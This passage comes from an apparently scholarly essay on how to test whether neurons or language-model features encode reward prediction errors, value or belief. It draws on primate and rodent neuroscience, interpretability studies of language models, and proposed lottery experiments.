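A3 requires the same response to every fully expected outcome. In the mathematics experiments, a fully expected outcome is a paragraph that leaves the chance of success unchanged, for example because the model always solves the problem or never does. Such a paragraph has an error of 0. Xu and colleagues dropped errors of 0.3 or less in both training and evaluation, which removed every case that could have tested A3.

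Dropping small errors makes practical sense because many small measured errors will be noise. If researchers estimate a true chance of 0.5 from ten completions, the estimate has a standard error of 0.16, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.22.

But dropping them also makes rival signals look more like an RPE. Suppose the chances of success before and after a paragraph are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A signal that encodes only the chance afterwards has a correlation of 0.71 with the TD error. Dropping errors of 0.3 or less in either direction removes about half of the paragraphs and raises the correlation to 0.89.

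Even with the missing paragraphs restored, a test of A3 would need the original activations. For the dopamine probe, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average over a response and divided by its standard deviation within that response. A neuron might stay near 5 throughout a problem the model is sure to solve and near −5 throughout one it is sure to fail. That neuron plainly violates A3, but after the subtraction it averages 0 on both problems.

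The Llama study comes closer to a usable test. Once the player has learned the game, 9 points and 6 points are both fully expected, so a reward prediction error feature should respond equally to them. Runs in which Llama settled on different paths could be used to compare these responses, but the study reports correlations instead.

A3 would also help interpret a more recent result. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate a maze whose symbols had no prior good or bad associations. The researchers extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. Adding the punishment direction to a model's activations led it to describe itself more negatively, even in tasks unrelated to the maze. The paper interprets these results as evidence of an estimate of how well the system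 is doing relative to its goals. Such an estimate should be higher after a fully expected win than after a fully expected loss, whereas an RPE should be the same after both.

### Whose expectation is it?

Both studies also took the expectation from outside the model. They used the share of completions from a given point that reach the right answer, which may not match any expectation contained in the model's activations. Suppose the model usually makes a particular mistake on a problem. If a paragraph happens to avoid that mistake, the measured chance of success might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, a prediction error of 0.4. But if the model's own estimate was 0.9 both before and after the paragraph, the prediction error based on that estimate would be 0.

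The model also never received the reward. The researchers' software checked the answer after the model had finished writing, so a dopamine neuron in the model could respond only to progress or trouble within the reasoning. In the monkey experiments, this would be like recording a neuron's response to the tone that predicts juice but never to the juice itself.

In the game, the expectation came from a Q-learner that the researchers fitted to Llama's choices. This is the usual method in brain imaging, and it is open to the same objections here. In the grid, the expectations belonged to the agents whose moves Llama was reading. A perfect match there would show that Llama tracks another agent's prediction errors, which is different from having its own.

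### A lottery written in the prompt

A more direct experiment would describe a lottery in the prompt, reveal the prize and measure the feature's activation. Prizes of plus and minus $5 with five win probabilities would give the same eight combinations of lottery and prize as in the brain scans. Researchers should choose the feature in advance from earlier work. If they tested only neuron 1,517, for example, they would not need to correct for searching through thousands of candidates.

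The simplest prompt gives the chance of winning and then reports that the player won or lost. One problem with this prompt is that a feature may respond to the words "won" and "lost" themselves. Another is that it may respond to how improbable the word was. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that appeared. In base 2, a word with a probability of 0.25 has a surprise of 2 bits. If the model's predictions match the stated odds, this surprise acts like salience.

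A feature that responds only to improbable words would therefore fail A1 and A2. But a feature whose response equals this surprise, with a positive sign after a good word and a negative sign after a bad one, would pass. At win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its responses to a win would be 2, 1, 0.42 and 0. At win probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, its responses to a loss would be 0, −0.42, −1 and −2. These responses follow the order an RPE requires, even though the feature combines only a word's tone with its improbability as text.

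Researchers can avoid both problems by drawing one number from 1 to 4. The prompt lists which numbers win $5 and which lose $5, then gives the number drawn. If one number wins, the chance of winning is 0.25, and if all four win, it is 1. Each number always has a probability of 0.25, so the text is equally surprising in all eight cells.

| Report of the result | Outcome | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
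|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Won" or "lost" | Win | – | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| "Won" or "lost" | Loss | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Number from 1 to 4 | Win | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number from 1 to 4 | Loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

The table gives the surprise of the word or number in bits. With numbers, the misleading feature would be 2 for every win and −2 for every loss, so it would look like a signal of reward alone and fail A3.

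There are 16 ways to choose which of the four numbers win, and four possible draws for each, so 64 prompts cover every case. Each number is then drawn equally often in each of the eight cells. If a feature's activation is 4 units higher when the number 3 is drawn, the average in every cell rises by exactly 1 and the comparisons between cells don't change. Fifty wordings would bring the total to 3,200 prompts. Half of them should list the losing numbers first, so that a feature cannot pass by responding to the length of the first list.

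Language models may assign higher probability to some numbers than others, or to happy endings. Researchers can use the probability that the model assigned to the number drawn to check that the average surprise is equal across the cells, which they can't do with a person in a scanner. They should read the feature at the end of a fixed sentence that follows every result, such as "The draw is over", to avoid comparing activations at different words.

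*Negative Before Positive* used a related control, keeping the topic of a text the same while switching between good and bad news. The model's responses changed sign, so they were not responses to the topic. However, they could still reflect either good news or better-than-expected news, and separating the two requires changing the odds as well.

### Does the prize matter to the model?

Unlike a monkey that drinks the juice, a language model does not receive the $5, so a feature might pass the test because it tracks how well the person in the story does. Researchers could check this by telling the model to earn as many points as possible and running three versions of the draw, in which the points go to the model, to a stranger, or to a rival whose gains are the model's losses. The feature's responses should reverse when the rival wins if it encodes errors about the model's assigned goal,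 but not if it encodes good news for whoever the text mentions.

The symbols in the maze study may be a closer equivalent of juice, because its models learned to seek some and avoid others through actual rewards and punishments. An experiment could use these symbols as the prizes in a lottery, with their meanings swapped in half of the trained models.

The experiment should also check that the model uses the odds. Hart kept only the recording sessions in which the rats chose the better lever often enough, and researchers could likewise keep only models that reliably choose the better of two draws. If a model's choices don't depend on the odds, finding that its feature activations don't either is weak evidence about whether those features could encode an RPE.

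Failing this test would not refute the claim about dopamine neurons in mathematics, because a signal may follow one kind of outcome and not another, as the ventral striatum did with money and pain. A fairer test would use mathematics problems. Researchers could sort the problems by how often the model solves them, from almost never to almost always, let the model answer, and then tell it whether the answer was correct, so that it finally receives the outcome. The prizes would be "correct" and "incorrect". Researchers would still be estimating the model's expectation from its measured success rates, so they would need to check that estimate against the model's own confidence.

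### Testing the test on a known error

If no feature passes, the language model may lack an RPE, or the experiment may be unable to detect one. A positive control, a case where the answer is known, can distinguish these possibilities. A simple reinforcement-learning agent is a good choice because its training program calculates the TD error explicitly.

The agent sees one of the five lotteries, predicts its value and then receives the prize. After enough training, its TD error should match the RPE in the eight-cell table. Researchers would apply the same noise, averaging and statistical tests to this error as to the language model's features. If the TD error fails the tests, the procedure is faulty.

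The agent would also help set the margin for A3. If it starts with an expectation of 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1, it expects about $4.50 from a certain win after 22 tries, so its error is still about 0.5. For a certain loss, the error is about −0.5. The two errors differ by about 1, so the agent would fail A3 with a smaller margin, even though it computes a TD error on every trial.

Two signals from the same agent, the reward it receives and its prediction of that reward, should fail A3. A procedure that passes either one cannot identify an RPE.

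The training program computes the reward prediction error (RPE) outside the agent's network, so the agent's activations don't have to contain it. Researchers could test whether the method can find an RPE in activations by adding one themselves. For each lottery prompt, they would multiply the known RPE by a chosen strength and add the result along one direction in the language model's activations. The weakest added signal that still passes the test would indicate how small a natural RPE the experiment could detect.

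Recent training methods offer a positive control within a language model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that learns to estimate value from a model's own activations during reinforcement learning. The training program subtracts this estimate from the reward as a baseline, which produces an explicit prediction error. According to the paper, earlier work used the value and dopamine neurons only after training was complete. Researchers could apply the axioms to the explicit error and to the model's neurons on the same problems. If the explicit error passes and no neuron does, the model may have learned from a prediction error that its activations do not carry.

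## What would show that a signal represents value?

The value of an option is how much a chooser wants it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes value as a combination of everything that makes a reward more or less desirable, such as its size, probability, delay and required effort, and adds that only an agent's actions can reveal it. To test a value signal, researchers therefore need choices as well as recordings, and the signal has to match the ranking of options that the choices show.

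### Deriving the conditions

Let s(x) be the size of the signal when the chooser considers option x. If the signal represents value, then s(x) = F(u(x)), where u is a utility function that describes the choices and F always rises. Choices vary from trial to trial, so preferring x to y here means choosing x more than half the time when x and y are the only options. Four conditions follow:

- Ordering: if the chooser prefers x to y, then s(x) > s(y).
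- Indifference: if the chooser picks x and y equally often, then s(x) = s(y).
- Invariance: s(x) does not depend on where x appears, which movement obtains it or what else is on offer.
- Updating: when preferences change, the signal changes so that ordering and indifference still hold.

If each option has a single response, ordering and indifference are also sufficient, because the responses can then serve as the utilities. Some neurons fire less for better options, so for them F is decreasing and the ordering condition reverses. With five options and no ties, noise would produce the right order 1 time in 120, or 1 time in 60 if either direction counts.

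The conditions also restrict the choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that someone whose choices form a cycle, as Algenon's did, cannot be following values that ignore the other options. But consistent choices do not prove that a signal is invariant. A signal equal to the utility of an option minus the utility of its alternative depends on what else is on offer, yet choices that follow it never form a cycle.

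Any account that defines value by choice requires ordering, indifference and updating, but researchers disagree about how closely a value signal has to match what the chooser does. Wu and Glimcher expect the brain's value signals to agree with choice even when the choices violate utility theory, because the signals cause the choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that values inferred from choices sometimes differ from values inferred from neurons, because processes that occur after the values are compared also affect the choice. If so, a true value signal could fail the ordering condition. Researchers who make this argument need separate evidence of the later process, because otherwise they could use the argument to excuse any failure.

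Which invariances a value signal should have depends much more on the theory. In monkeys, value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represent the value of a particular juice wherever it appears. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found similar groups of cells in mice, but those cells represented the options by their location. A mouse could choose perfectly well with a signal for the value of whatever is on the left. Value can also depend on the movement required. If one juice takes more effort to get, its value should be lower, and a signal that ignored the effort would be wrong.

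Signals can also depend on the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes neurons that respond more steeply when the range is narrow. Suppose apple juice offers are worth up to 10 and grape juice offers up to 5, and the firing rate of the neurons for each juice rises linearly from 0 to 20 spikes per second across that juice's range. An offer worth 4 then evokes 8 spikes per second if it is apple and 16 if it is grape, so comparing the rates alone would favor grape. In the experiments, changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, which implies that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. A fair test of ordering should therefore compare responses within one range, after the neurons have had time to adjust.

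### Monkeys choosing between juices

In an experiment published in 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred the relative value of the juices from the choices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape or three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey.

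According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, three quantities explained the neurons' activity better than total value, the difference in value, and many other alternatives. The table shows how each type of cell would respond at this exchange rate.

| Offer | Choice | Offer value of grape | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 3 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 3 | 6 | Apple |
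| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 6 | 6 | Grape |

Only the chosen-value cell puts both juices on one scale, responding equally to six drops of apple and two of grape. But its response depends on which juice the monkey chose, so it may be a result of the decision rather than an input to it. An offer-value cell could be an input, but it responds to only one juice, so it cannot rank grape against apple. Its response also rises with the amount of that juice, as it would if the cell measured volume.

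To separate value from volume, researchers can change how much the animal wants a fixed amount. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, varied the cost of the action and found that offer-value signals combined this cost with the type and amount of juice. Researchers can also let the animal drink its fill of a juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that then responded less to the odour that predicted the juice. The odour had not changed, so the weaker response is evidence that the neurons' signal updated with the juice's value to the animal.

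Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested invariance in a second study, published in 2008, by adding a third juice. Neurons that encoded the value of one juice typically responded to it the same way whichever of the other two juices was the alternative.

### Signals that follow indifference curves

*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) reports a stricter test of ordering and indifference. Monkeys chose between bundles of the same two juices. Bundles that a monkey likes equally lie on the same indifference curve, and the monkey prefers any bundle on a higher curve.

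One monkey, for example, was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. The table compares four possible signals, with value measured in millilitres of blackcurrant at a constant exchange rate.

| Bundle | Blackcurrant | Grape | Total liquid | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
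| 0.8 ml blackcurrant | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 ml blackcurrant, 0.3 ml grape | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 ml blackcurrant, 0.3 ml grape | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The monkey likes the first two bundles equally and prefers the third. Only the value signal matches these preferences. A signal of blackcurrant or total liquid is largest for the first bundle, and a signal of grape is the same for the second and third.

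The researchers tested each neuron with at least nine bundles on three to five curves. To pass, a neuron's response had to vary with both juices, rise or fall steadily from curve to curve, and show no significant change along a curve. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 139 of 325 task-related neurons (43%) passed, including 41 that fired less for better bundles. Another 68 (21%) failed because their responses also changed along the curves. When both bundles contained juice, 152 of 391 (39%) passed and 57 (15%) failed for the same reason.

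The requirement of no significant change along a curve has the same weakness as an ordinary test of A3, because noise helps a neuron pass. The researchers also counted a neuron if it passed in any one of four phases of the trial. Suppose a neuron's response changes along the curves, and the test has a 50% chance of detecting this in each phase. If the phases are independent and the neuron meets the other requirements, it will pass in at least one phase 94% of the time.

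The results across neurons are more convincing. On average, the neurons' responses implied about the same exchange rate between two juices as the monkeys' choices did, for all five pairs of juices. The researchers also predicted 585 responses to bundles they had not used to draw the neurons' curves, and more than 90% fell within the expected margin of error. A classifier using the neurons' activity identified which of two bundles was on the higher curve more than 80% of the time, but it could not separate bundles on the same curve. The pattern was similar with neurons the researchers had not selected for passing the test. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to people choosing between milkshakes and reported responses in the striatum and midbrain, among other regions.

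Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also tested 56 neurons with the rule that separated Colvin from the other snack eaters, which requires the best option in a large set to remain the best in a smaller one. In 30 neurons, the monkey's favourite of three bundles evoked the largest response both before and after the researchers removed one of the others. But in 14 of these 30, the size of that response changed significantly when the set shrank, so they satisfy ordering within each set but not invariance. The other 16 showed no detectable effect of the other options.

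This experiment did not test updating, because the researchers discarded trials once a monkey had drunk enough of one juice to shift its exchange rate. In later recordings that included such shifts, chosen-value signals followed the change in preferences.

### Value neurons in unrelated data

Other studies look for action values, the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as choosing the left-hand option. Researchers usually estimate two action values, Q1 and Q2, by fitting a learning model to the animal's choices. They then look for neurons whose firing correlates significantly with exactly one of these values. Studies of the striatum have reported that 10% to 40% of neurons met this criterion.

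In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied this method to 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same percentage as for simulated neurons that did encode an action value. In this simulation, a positive result therefore didn't help distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

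The false positives arise because the neuron's firing rate and the estimated action value both change slowly, and two slowly changing series often rise or fall together by chance. The usual significance test treats every trial as independent, but each series is nearly the same from one trial to the next. Collecting more trials does not help and can even increase the share of false positives, because the correlation needed for significance gets smaller as trials are added, while the drift continues to produce correlations by chance.

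The activity of real neurons drifts enough to make them appear to encode value when they don't. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and compared them with action values from a simulated task that the animals had never performed. Their analysis classified 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as "action-value neurons".

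Their remedy is to compare each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. The activity of a true action-value neuron should match the values from its own session unusually well. In one set of recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this comparison reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. But it detected only 29% of simulated action-value neurons, so the low count does not show that the rats' brains contained none.

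A neuron can also appear to encode an action's value when it actually encodes the policy, which is the animal's probability of choosing an action. An animal can learn a policy without estimating how good each action is, by adjusting this probability according to whether each choice is rewarded. Policy neurons correlate with both action values, in opposite directions. But noise often hides one of the two correlations, and the usual method misclassified 38% of simulated policy neurons as action-value neurons.

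A better design separates the sum of the action values from their difference. For example, the reward probabilities for two actions could be 0.1 and 0.5 in the first condition, 0.9 and 0.5 in the second, 0.5 and 0.9 in the third, and 0.5 and 0.1 in the fourth. The sums are then 0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.6, and the differences are −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, so the sums and differences are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, a neuron that tracks how good the situation is overall should follow only the sum, and an action-value neuron should follow both. When the four conditions were in random order, 32% of simulated action-value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons were classified as action-value neurons.

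Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. They first tested four stricter methods on simulated neurons with realistic drift, and each gave about 5% false positives. With three of the methods, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except one part of the striatum. With the fourth, a comparison with other sessions, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas. They argue that this comparison was too strict for their data, because the rats' sessions had similar schedules and therefore similar action values. They also examined data from monkeys whose options varied randomly between trials, which removes the slow trend in value.

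Drift therefore cannot explain all the evidence for action values. The reply is less decisive about whether the neurons encode policy instead. Depending on the area, 26% to 63% of the rats' action-value neurons also followed the sum of the values, and 13% to 43% followed the difference. At most 23% followed an action value alone, so most carried mixtures. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already pointed out that if a neuron encodes aQ1 + bQ2, researchers must decide which values of a and b count as representing an action value before they can test whether it does.

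### The case that the brain does not compute value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that many neurons' activity varies with value, but question whether any neurons function to encode it. Economists use utility to summarise choices, and a summary of someone's choices need not correspond to anything in that person's brain.

An animal could choose consistently without assigning a value to each option. Suppose a monkey takes the grape juice unless there is more than three times as much apple. It only compares amounts, but it makes the same choices as an animal that values grape at three times as much as apple, so its choices satisfy every test of consistency. Hayden and Niv point to research on such rules of thumb, and to the possibility that animals learn directly what to do, as in the policy model.

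In a commentary answering a similar argument about rules of thumb, Padoa-Schioppa (2015, in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*) had argued that choices probably depend on the value signals, because neurons in these regions encode value and damage to these regions selectively disrupts economic choice. In one study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe, patients with orbitofrontal damage made cyclic choices between foods more often than other people. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region in monkeys disrupted the comparison between juices without changing the value of either offer.

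The evidence from damage is mixed. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can manage simple value-based behaviour without the orbitofrontal cortex if they have experienced the values directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which the animal can use to predict outcomes and their value. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports a null result for one part of the region, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes earlier lesion and inactivation results as conflicting. Cyclic choices after brain damage are also weak evidence against rules of thumb, since damage could make someone apply a rule inconsistently.

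The recordings with bundles are harder for the sceptics to explain, because the monkey's rule would not require any neuron to respond equally to two different mixtures that the monkey likes equally. But most of these signals could be predictions of how good the coming drink will be, which the brain might use for learning or motivation rather than for choosing. The four conditions can show that a signal has the form of a value, but not what the brain uses it for.

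### Utilities in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, assuming that it varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

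P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Random preferences among any three outcomes would form a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations, and the probes were more accurate in larger models.

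The low rate of cycles shows that the choices are consistent, at least when the question is asked this way. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question, and that small differences in method can change a study's conclusions. Averaging over both orders can also make a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, because it will appear to choose each outcome half the time.

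A small improvement to one option can distinguish true indifference from an even split with another cause. If a model is truly indifferent between saving ten paintings and saving ten sculptures, it should prefer saving eleven paintings to saving ten sculptures. If it still splits its choices evenly, it was probably choosing by the options' position or has no settled preference, and the indifference condition does not apply to that pair.

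The probes provide evidence about ordering, because they show that one can roughly reconstruct the ranking from the activations. This is weaker evidence than finding a signal that itself follows the ranking, since the probe may be producing the ranking by combining other features, for instance by adding up how many people an outcome affects and how pleasant the sentence sounds.

### Positive wording, difficulty and confidence

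Positive wording is a serious rival explanation because it would also produce consistent choices. A model that always picked the more cheerful sentence would have no cycles in its preferences, and a probe for tone would predict its utilities very well. Researchers could separate tone from preference with pairs such as "The epidemic killed nobody" and "The charming festival was a delight", where a model may well prefer the first despite its grimmer words.

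Bundles offer a more exact test. An outcome could be that a charity delivers a certain number of meals and blankets. Researchers would use the model's choices to find its exchange rate between the two, then check whether a feature responds equally to different mixtures that the model chooses equally often. As with the juices, some preferred bundles should contain fewer meals than the alternative and others fewer blankets, so that a feature counting only one item would fail. Only the numbers in the wording would change. As with A3, the test would need a margin within which responses count as equal.

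The 2026 maze study, which reported a shared "functional welfare axis", largely avoids the problem of wording because its symbols had no good or bad associations before training. But a contrast between two classes cannot show that a direction tracks degrees of value. Showing that would require pairing symbols with rewards of several sizes and finding that the direction ranks them in the same order as the model's choices. The control for topic in *Negative Before Positive* does not show what the model would choose.

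Xu and colleagues found value neurons in models solving mathematics problems. The main alternative explanation is that these neurons encode difficulty, since question length predicted success almost as well on one test. Researchers could separate difficulty from value by assigning points to the problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem worth 10 points and a 90% chance of solving an easy one worth 1 point. The expected rewards are 2 points and 0.9 points, so a value signal should be higher for the hard problem, and a signal of likely success should be higher for the easy one. The model would also have to choose which problem to attempt. If it always picked the easy one, its choices would give no reason to expect a higher value signal for the hard one.

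Confidence in a choice can also be mistaken for value. Choosing an outcome worth 9 over one worth 8 is a close decision with a high chosen value, while choosing 5 over 1 is an easier decision with a lower chosen value. A study that compares only good outcomes with bad ones cannot separate value from confidence, because the choice gets easier as the chosen outcome gets better.

Slow drift could also affect the features that Demircan and colleagues found in Llama. Researchers could test for this as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did with neurons, by checking whether a feature matches the values from its own run of the game better than the values from the other 99 runs.

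Updating may be the easiest condition to test in a language model, because researchers can change the model's preferences by training. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to make choices closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Researchers could fit a probe before such training and apply it unchanged afterwards. Its predictions should shift with the new choices if it tracks the model's preferences, but stay roughly the same if it tracks the tone of the sentences. A failure to shift would be harder to interpret, because training can also move information to a different direction in the activations, where the old probe would miss it.

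## What would show that a signal represents belief?

The reward people expect depends on how much they value each possible outcome and how likely they believe it is. These beliefs are as hard to observe as values, but a signal that encodes a reward prediction error (RPE) can be used to measure them, because the response to a given prize is smaller when the person expected more.

### Reading beliefs from a prediction error

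Suppose a brain signal has satisfied the axioms in the $5 experiment, and its responses to a win at known probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 7.5, 5 and 2.5. The same person now spins a wheel with hidden odds and wins $5, and the signal is 6. Because 6 falls between 5 and 7.5, the person must have expected more than from the 0.25 lottery and less than from the 0.5 lottery. If expected reward depends only on how likely a win seems, the person put the chance of winning between 0.25 and 0.5. Adding more lotteries with known odds would narrow the range.

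Responses to losses provide a check. At the same three probabilities they are −2.5, −5 and −7.5, so a loss from the hidden wheel should evoke a response between −2.5 and −5. A response of −6 would imply a belief between 0.5 and 0.75. No single belief could then explain both responses, so the signal would violate A2.

A low expectation can also come from ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for many people's dislike of unknown odds. To separate this from a belief that red is unlikely, researchers could pay for red on some spins and for blue on others. Someone who merely thinks red is unlikely must think blue is likely. If the signal implies a probability of 0.4 for each color, it can't reflect belief alone, because the wheel always stops on one of the two and their probabilities should add up to 1.

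In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues set out to compare beliefs inferred from brain activity with behaviour. In their experiment, a wheel of fortune pays $50, $25 or nothing. The researchers reveal the wheel's composition gradually, so participants can update their beliefs as they watch. At a random moment, the researchers ask what probability of winning $50 would be as good as playing the wheel.

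The answer mainly measures belief if the wheel's prize is also $50, but if the prize is $25, it also depends on how much the person values the smaller prize. Someone who sees a 0.6 chance of $25 and answers 0.3 values $25 half as much as $50. An answer of 0.36 would mean they value it 60% as much, a sign of risk aversion.

The gradual reveal should also let researchers follow a belief as it changes. If new information raises the chance of winning $50 from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected winnings rise by $10, giving a temporal-difference error of $10 before any prize arrives. Winning then gives a further error of $15.

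In a pilot with 55 people, the answers closely followed the true probability when the prizes were the same and were slightly pessimistic when part of the wheel was hidden. Bucher and colleagues presented the project in 2022, while the brain imaging was in progress. They do not appear to have published the imaging results, so we don't yet know whether activity in the ventral striatum implies the same beliefs as people's answers.

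Experiments on mice give some evidence that dopamine signals reflect belief. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes 11 mice that received small rewards in some blocks of five trials and large rewards in others. The same odour came before every reward, so it did not reveal the type of block. The researchers sometimes gave rewards of intermediate size, and dopamine activity did not rise steadily with reward size.

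An RPE should behave this way if the mouse infers which type of block it is in. Suppose small blocks usually give a reward of 1 and large blocks a reward of 10. If the mouse believes it is in a small block, a reward of 4 exceeds its expectation by 3. If it believes it is in a large block, a reward of 7 falls short by 3, so the larger reward evokes the smaller response. A researcher who treated the odour as a single lottery would report a violation of A1, although the signal is an ordinary RPE calculated from a belief.

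In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options while a hidden state switched at random. Bayesian models, which update beliefs about this state by the rules of probability, matched both the mice's choices and their dopamine release better than non-Bayesian models did. The study compared particular models, so it is open to Caplin and Dean's objection to horse races.

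### A warning from research on confidence

Confidence in a choice is a belief that the choice is correct. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (2016), Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs proposed that people's feeling of confidence comes from a Bayesian calculation of the probability that a choice is correct, given the evidence as the chooser perceived it. Researchers can't observe that perception, so Sanders and his co-authors simulated the calculation and looked for patterns that an experiment could reveal.

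In their model, perceived evidence is the true evidence plus random noise, and the chooser picks the side that the perceived evidence favours. The table gives the average confidence if the noise follows a normal distribution and the experiment uses each of a wide range of evidence strengths equally often. Strength is in standard deviations of the noise.

| True strength of the evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
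|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct choices | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Confidence in wrong choices | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

When there is no evidence either way, confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75 even though only half the choices are right. Confidence in wrong choices falls as the evidence gets stronger, because errors occur only when noise outweighs the evidence, and it usually does so only narrowly. Higher confidence also goes with higher accuracy, both overall and at every strength of evidence.

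Over 22,427 trials, five people judged which ear was receiving faster clicks. Another 27 people judged which of two countries had the larger population. Both groups' confidence ratings showed all four patterns.

However, William Adler and Wei Ji Ma showed in 2018 that the two most distinctive patterns, the average of 0.75 and the falling confidence in errors, are neither necessary nor sufficient for Bayesian confidence. The average is 0.75 only when the noise is small compared with the range of evidence. If the strongest evidence in the experiment is only one standard deviation of the noise, the same Bayesian calculation gives about 0.66. The patterns also don't require any calculation of probability. Someone who only rated how lopsided the clicks seemed would also be less confident in errors when the true evidence was strong.

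*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) identifies another exception. If people can also tell how easy each trial is, ideal confidence can rise with the strength of the evidence even for wrong choices. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* varied both the evidence and its reliability. People took reliability into account, but simple non-Bayesian rules described their ratings better than the Bayesian calculation.

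Researchers have tested language models for the same patterns. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that GPT-4's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less clearly than people's did, and that the separation depended on the question format. This may show a real weakness in GPT-4's confidence, but a missing pattern can't rule out that the confidence is Bayesian.

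The RPE axioms are a stronger test than a list of patterns that a belief should produce. Caplin and Dean proved that, with two prizes, any signal that satisfies the axioms fits an RPE model, whereas a signal could show every pattern on the list without representing belief.

### Four standards for a language model

Economists often measure beliefs with payments. For example, they might ask someone for the probability x of an event, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. A person who wants to earn as much as possible on average should then state their true belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this could work for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking for a representation of truth in the model's activations instead, since researchers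 can inspect these in full. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: the beliefs that researchers read from the representation should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the beliefs should be logically consistent, should cover combinations of sentences and should not change when a sentence is reworded.
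- Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should use the representation as a belief when it works out what to write.

Accuracy is necessary because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations, so truth coincided with something much simpler. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

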